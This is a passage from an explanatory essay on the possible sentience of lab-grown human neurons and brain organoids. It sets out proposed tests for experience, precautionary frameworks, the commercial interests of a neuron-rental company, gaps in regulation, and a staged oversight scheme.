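Suppose that a culture's firing pattern is either good, so that it returns most balls, or bad. Let p be the chance that feedback turns a good pattern into a bad one in a given minute, and let q be the chance that it turns a bad pattern into a good one. In the long run, the share of time that the culture spends in good patterns is

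q ÷ (p + q)

If random pulses often shuffle the connections and regular bursts rarely disturb them, q might be 0.3 and p might be 0.1. The culture would then spend 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 75% of its time in good patterns. It would seem to want to hit the ball, although the calculation includes no goal and no measure of how good or bad anything is.

Experiments could distinguish shuffling from something more like a preference. The random and regular pulses should have the same number, voltage and duration, so that only their predictability differs. Experimenters could send a warning pulse shortly before the random ones. A culture whose connections only get shuffled can't improve until the random pulses arrive, but one that has learned that the warning predicts them could change its firing in time to prevent them. Experimenters could then change which firing patterns prevent the pulses and see whether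 the culture finds the new ones.

If a culture passed, it would be reasonable to use the word "prefer" in the sense that a chess program prefers to keep its queen. To say that the culture *disliked* random pulses, we would also need evidence that receiving them felt bad. Predictability isn't a good stand-in for pleasure, since people enjoy being surprised by thrillers and get bored by a ticking clock.

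### A combined battery

A useful set of tests would check for pattern detection and pain separately, since tissue could pass one test and fail the other. UC Santa Cruz (2025) has announced a $1.9 million project, led by Tal Sharf, to develop benchmarks for learning in organoids, which would also help monitor the organoids for signs of consciousness. *Brain organoids and brain disease organoids model* (2026) says that national guidelines issued in China in 2025 already require researchers to cross-check for consciousness with more than one kind of measurement.

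| Test | What a pass would justify | What a failure would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Pulses from two sites produce different responses | Going on to the other tests | Checking the chip and the health of the cells; no conclusion about experience |
| Rare and missing pulses, with controls for adaptation | Saying that the tissue detects patterns | Treating a pass on harder sequence tests with suspicion |
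| Globally odd series, including series from new sites | A moderately higher probability of conscious processing, if simple control tissue fails | A slightly lower probability |
| Perturbational complexity under several drugs | A moderately higher probability of experience, if control tissue doesn't show the human pattern | A slightly lower probability |
| Avoidance, with a partner that gets the same pulses | Saying that the tissue learned to avoid the pulses | Almost nothing |
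| Releasing a painkiller only when capsaicin is present | A somewhat higher probability of sentience, and a pause in experiments with capsaicin | Almost nothing, since tissue might feel pain and be unable to learn the task |

Besides retina and spinal cord, the controls should include a simulated network with a working memory of a few seconds. The team should also repeat the global test under light propofol. If the global response disappeared at a dose that left the local response intact, the organoid would resemble a human brain more specifically than if it had only passed the test, because a general drop in neural activity should weaken both responses.

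Passing the global test with all these controls might justify a likelihood ratio of about 5, the same guess as for a clear result on perturbational complexity. If the two results were independent, together they would raise a 1% estimate that an organoid is conscious to about 20%. But well-connected tissue is more likely to do well on both tests, so a combined ratio of about 7 seems more realistic, giving an estimate of about 7%.

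Failing the global test would matter less. If conscious organoids passed as often as brain-injured patients who can communicate, about half would fail, so a failure would lower a 1% estimate only to about 0.5%. Conscious organoids would probably fail more often than that, because nothing ensures that they attend to the pulses, so the estimate should fall even less.

The sequence and complexity tests should come first because they don't need a stimulus meant to hurt. If an organoid did well on both, a capsaicin test would become more informative but harder to justify ethically.

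## How should researchers act while the question is open?

No test can prove that neural tissue is sentient, so a laboratory that waits for proof before protecting its tissue will never protect it. If it instead protects everything not proven insentient, it will have to include even simple devices such as thermostats. The serious proposals fall between these two policies and differ over how much evidence should trigger precautions and how burdensome those precautions may be.

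### Sentience candidates

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, asks in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) whether a system is a *sentience candidate*. A system qualifies if the evidence points to a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough for people to work out what might harm the system and how to prevent it. A system that falls short can still be an *investigation priority* if further research might make it a candidate and people are already treating it in ways that would matter if it were one.

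Precautions for candidates should be in proportion to the risk. They should be strong enough to reduce it, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with how society handles similar risks. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens to make these judgements after hearing from experts, because expertise in neurons doesn't give anyone special authority to decide which risks are acceptable.

The main reason to accept this approach is that experts will probably disagree for decades while laboratories keep stimulating tissue. Choosing to wait for agreement leaves the tissue to bear the whole risk.

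Critics can object that a "realistic possibility" of sentience depends on which theories one takes seriously. Integrated information theory would make nearly every living culture a candidate, and perhaps a photodiode as well. Birch's second condition limits this problem by requiring that we know enough to design precautions. Even someone who accepts the theory doesn't know what would be good or bad for a photodiode, so they can't design precautions for it. Nearly the same is true of a flat culture, since nobody knows whether random pulses, or anything else, are unpleasant for it. A flat culture therefore fits better among the investigation priorities.

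Birch proposes a more definite trigger for organoids, a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. He and Heather Browning earlier argued for precaution with organoids that have a functioning midbrain. Croxford and Bayne may be right that isolated midbrain tissue has nothing to model, but that is a better argument against banning such tissue than against having someone examine it.

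### Rules borrowed from animal research

Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu propose limits on research that get stricter with the mental abilities an organoid might have. Organoids with no prospect of consciousness would need only the ordinary rules for stem-cell research. Those that might be conscious would get protections like those for laboratory animals, and any with more advanced mental abilities would get stricter ones. This has the advantage of treating organoids and animals consistently. If a mouse's possible pain has to be justified and kept to a minimum, it is hard to see why an organoid's shouldn't be.

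Animal researchers in many countries follow the "3Rs": *replace* animals where possible, *reduce* the number used, and *refine* procedures to cause less suffering. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* (Jackson, 2024) explains why these rules fit organoids imperfectly. Vets know what a mouse needs and can recognise when it is in distress, but no profession has that expertise for organoids. Replacement could also become circular, with laboratories using organoids to spare animals and animals to spare organoids.

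Giving neuron cultures the same protection as research animals would also permit serious harm. Jackson reports that British researchers carried out about 2.76 million procedures on animals in 2022, of which 41,418 caused severe suffering. A country that permits these procedures can't consistently ban all work on tissue with a small chance of feeling anything, unless human origin matters a great deal in itself. One could equally conclude that the animal rules are too lax.

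According to Jackson, a group of American neuroscientists at a 2019 neuroscience meeting called for a complete moratorium on organoid research until laboratories could screen for consciousness. Milford and colleagues propose a less strict precaution for DishBrain. Until there is some agreement on what consciousness is and how to measure it, they want limits on the number and types of neurons, the uses of such systems and the length of experiments. A limit on cell types makes sense, because theories of pain give reasons to care about some types more than others. A limit on neuron number is harder to defend, since it would restrict a harmless large culture more than a small piece of tissue with a working brainstem.

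### What caution costs

Opponents of early restrictions argue that limiting research could harm patients. Jackson gives the example of the Zika virus, which can cause severe brain malformations in babies whose mothers catch it during pregnancy. Researchers who infected organoids saw the virus killing cells that would have become neurons, an effect they had not seen in mice. A ban on organoids would have blocked that discovery and might not have prevented any pain.

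The philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki, whom Jackson discusses, describes two possible errors, which are experimenting on something that deserves protection and forbidding experiments on something that doesn't. He argues that anyone who takes a precautionary approach assumes the first error is worse, and needs to defend that assumption. Jackson replies that this objection works against a ban but not against milder precautions, which are meant to reduce possible suffering without eliminating every risk.

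A simple calculation helps to tell the two apart. A precaution is worth its cost C if

p × r × H > C

where p is the probability that the tissue can suffer, H is how bad the suffering would be if it can, and r is the share of that suffering the precaution would prevent. Suppose a laboratory would give up 1,000 hours of work to spare one culture if it knew the culture was suffering, and a precaution would prevent half the suffering. At a probability of 1%, the precaution is worth up to 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 hours. At 10%, it is worth up to 50. That is enough to justify lowering a voltage or filling in a form, but not abandoning a dementia project.

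The 1,000 hours are invented, and no one knows the right figure. But the calculation shows why a rental company has less excuse than a single laboratory for not protecting its cultures. If the company runs 1,000 cultures on the same software, one change to the default settings protects them all. Even at a probability of 0.1%, that change would be worth up to 500 hours of work.

The medical argument also applies to some uses much better than others. In New Atlas' *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers*, Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs says that drugs can affect neurons very differently when the neurons are playing a game. If so, games have a medical use. He also mentions that people have asked whether the neurons can mine Bitcoin, a use that could be restricted without harming patients.

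Neither error is easy to notice. Patients who miss a treatment because nobody developed it will probably never know, and a culture can't complain. But patients have advocates, some of whom made clear at the main international meeting on organoid ethics that they didn't want research to slow down. A culture's only representative is usually its owner. Jackson adds that if researchers may treat tissue as insentient as long as they don't know whether it is sentient, they have an incentive not to find out more.

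### A framework from the people selling the neurons

Kagan and five co-authors, including Savulescu and other bioethicists, published an ethical framework for cultured neurons in the journal *Biotechnology Advances*. Cortical Labs' press release, *Does a brain in a dish have moral rights?*, presents the framework as a starting point rather than a set of answers. Co-author Tamra Lysaght argues in it that even humanlike intelligence wouldn't necessarily give a biological computer moral status, because that depends on whether it can suffer. The company also lists benefits, such as lower energy use and drug tests on cells from people of more varied ancestry.

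Kagan calls the approach "anticipatory governance", which means identifying benefits and problems early and using them to steer the technology. He told New Atlas that the field should first agree on its terms and then find reliable markers of consciousness. If tissue turned out to be conscious, people would have to decide whether testing on it was right. He thinks tissue is very unlikely to turn out to be conscious, and that a cure for dementia might justify the tests even if it did.

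The framework benefits from having critics among its co-authors, some of whom, Kagan says, had previously written in favour of prohibiting such research. Savulescu's involvement also makes it harder to dismiss as publicity. Kagan told New Atlas that the bioethicists have no vested interest, which may be true, but Kagan, the lead author, does have one. He is chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, which sells and rents neurons, and limits on stimulation or running time would reduce what the company can offer.

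The commercial interest is a reason to check where the argument is convenient, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Kagan says "no one can regulate this yet because we don't understand it well enough". By that reasoning, the company can expand for as long as the uncertainty lasts, which may be a very long time. People who understand a technology well enough to sell it can at least write down which observations would make them stop.

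### Exaggeration and trust

Cortical Labs has described its work to potential customers as something like a new form of life, while suggesting to ethicists that there is little to worry about yet. Milford and colleagues contrast a company post announcing "an entirely new mode of being" with the team's measured article arguing against early restrictions.

*Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), from the 2025 Asilomar Conference, cites claims to have created sentience as an example of how researchers damage the whole field's credibility. Such claims frighten some people and give false hope to others, including patients. They could also harm any tissue that really did become sentient, because people who have repeatedly read that neurons in a dish are sentient, then learned that "sentient" meant something else, may ignore the first justified warning.

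Scientists can exaggerate reassurances too. Jackson argues that they shouldn't tell the public that organoids are incapable of consciousness, because nobody can be certain that this will always be true. An accurate statement would be something like "we have no good evidence that this tissue feels anything, and these results would change our minds". Participants at the conference suggested that journals could help by checking abstracts and press releases for exaggerated claims.

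### What the current rules cover

The most widely used guidance on organoids is the *Guidelines for Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation* from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). The latest version (1.2, August 2025) changed only the sections on embryo models, so the 2021 advice on brain organoids still stands. Jackson quotes that advice as exempting organoids in a dish from specialised review because no biological evidence pointed to consciousness or pain, but the conference report describes it as requiring researchers to report the work. On either account, no specialist committee has to approve the experiment.

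Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist who helped write the 2021 guidelines, told KIOS that his group had taken a "wait and see" attitude because it wasn't clear how soon the technology would become worrying. He now thinks the field has reached that point rather quickly.

The guidelines aren't law. They work mainly because funders and journals expect researchers to follow them. A customer who rents neurons for a private computing project may never apply for a grant or submit a paper, and so would face no pressure from either.

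British law has a similar gap. The Human Tissue Act 2004 protects people who donate tissue, but it doesn't count cell lines grown in a laboratory as "relevant material". Most organoids and cultures come from such lines, and Jackson explains that research on them doesn't need approval from an ethics committee. The law on animal experiments applies only if someone puts the tissue into an animal. As a result, researchers face fewer restrictions on living human brain tissue grown from a cell line than on a sample taken directly from a donor.

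Birch has suggested that the committee that advises the British government on animal research should also keep potentially sentient organoids under review. Jackson prefers a new specialist committee, which would draw on the existing committee's experience and could also protect the interests of cell donors. Hank Greely told The Scientist that organoids in the United States are neither human subjects nor animals, so neither of the country's two main review systems covers them.

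In *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research*, Collins reports that Greely, Sergiu Pasca and 15 co-authors called in a 2025 *Science* article for a permanent international process to monitor and guide the field. That November, Greely and Pasca brought more than 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others to Asilomar in California, where scientists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. Participants generally preferred flexible guidance to binding rules. They broadly felt, Collins writes, that fixed prohibitions could endanger medical benefits while the science was moving so fast.

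To monitor for sentience, conference participants proposed comparing organoids with simple animals, watching for signs that tissue represents its own internal state, and defining which combinations of size, complexity and function should trigger a mandatory review. But the report leaves defining those thresholds to a separate academic discussion. It calls for guidelines, to be drafted over the next two to three years, on animal welfare, donor consent, misuse, communication and medical treatments, but not on the welfare of the organoids themselves.

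According to Weiler, Lucia Melloni and her colleagues want a firmer approach, in which an international body would regulate organoid research with the public involved. Melloni attended the meeting and later co-designed the eight tests for organoids.

None of these rules or proposals deals specifically with the welfare of neurons sold or rented for computing. The 2025 Asilomar Conference came closest, but its report calls the ethical questions about biocomputing "largely theoretical". The moral status of the tissue may be theoretical, but customers could already rent human neurons by the week when the report appeared in September 2026.

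Donor consent is already a practical problem. Donors often give broad consent to future research, and Kataoka and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for uses that many people might object to. Someone who gave skin cells to help cure a disease may not want neurons grown from those cells to run a stranger's program. Kataoka and colleagues also point out that even specific consent has limits. If an organoid could suffer, it would be a third party, and donors can't sign away a third party's welfare.

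### One scheme, two dishes

A workable scheme needs triggers that people can observe without first settling what consciousness is. The scheme below has four steps, each adding to the one before. It combines Birch's idea of proportion with Koplin and Savulescu's rising limits, and could apply to companies as well as universities.

| Step | Flat culture of 800,000 neurons playing a game | Multi-region assembloid with a pain pathway |
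|---|---|---|
| Keep records of cell types, age, stimulation and donor consent | From the start | From the start |
| Outside review | If engineers plan to add pain-sensing or brainstem tissue, or to make the culture's survival depend on its firing | Before anyone joins the parts |
| Limit on stimulation | If the culture uses a warning to prevent random pulses, then finds a new way when the old one stops working | From the first use of capsaicin or any other stimulus that would hurt a person |
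| Halt | If it also shows the human pattern of complexity under several drugs, and control tissue doesn't | If a brainstem part produces sleep–wake cycles, or the tissue releases a painkiller only when capsaicin is present |

The flat culture needs only the first step today. It has no nociceptors, no brainstem and no separate regions, and recordings from similar cultures are slight evidence against experience. Neither a better score at Pong nor a count of 800,000 cells would trigger a review. Requiring a committee to approve every game would take time away from reviewing more worrying tissue.

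Researchers should take precautions that barely hinder their work. For example, if cultures learn just as well when the random pulses are no stronger than the rest of the stimulation, there is no reason to double the pulses' voltage, as the DishBrain experiment did.

The trigger for limiting stimulation deliberately requires more than simple learned avoidance. Even a culture that met it might not find the pulses unpleasant, but engineers could replace them with silence, and the main drawback would be slower learning. Rental companies could also record the stimulation that customers send and use the records to spot a program that punishes a culture far more than its task requires.

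The assembloid needs outside review from the beginning because its builders intend to reproduce the pathway that carries pain signals. If researchers want to test a painkiller on an assembloid with the four parts of Pasca's model, reviewers should first ask whether a simpler model would do. Sensory neurons joined to spinal cord tissue, without the thalamus or cortex, might be enough to show whether the drug blocks the signal.

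If the experiment needs all four parts, the team should use the lowest dose of capsaicin that gives a clear result, set the number of exposures in advance, and wash the capsaicin out afterwards. Alta Charo's argument that this model can't suffer is a good reason to allow the experiment, but it is too uncertain to justify skipping these precautions.

If the team adds a brainstem organoid, the project needs a new review even if the assembloid gets no bigger. Recordings might then show the whole assembloid alternating between active and quiet periods, and stopping when researchers silence the brainstem part. This would be a reason to suspect sleep–wake cycles, but simple cultures also alternate between bursts and silence, so reviewers would have to check that the pattern was more than that. If it was, the assembloid would meet Birch's trigger for a sentience candidate, and the capsaicin experiments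 should stop until an independent panel had examined the evidence.

A halt requires more than switching off the stimulation, because tissue that can feel might go on feeling without it. While the panel deliberates, the team could silence the neurons with tetrodotoxin, a toxin that can be washed out later. If the panel decides the suspicion was mistaken, the laboratory will have lost some weeks and perhaps one assembloid.
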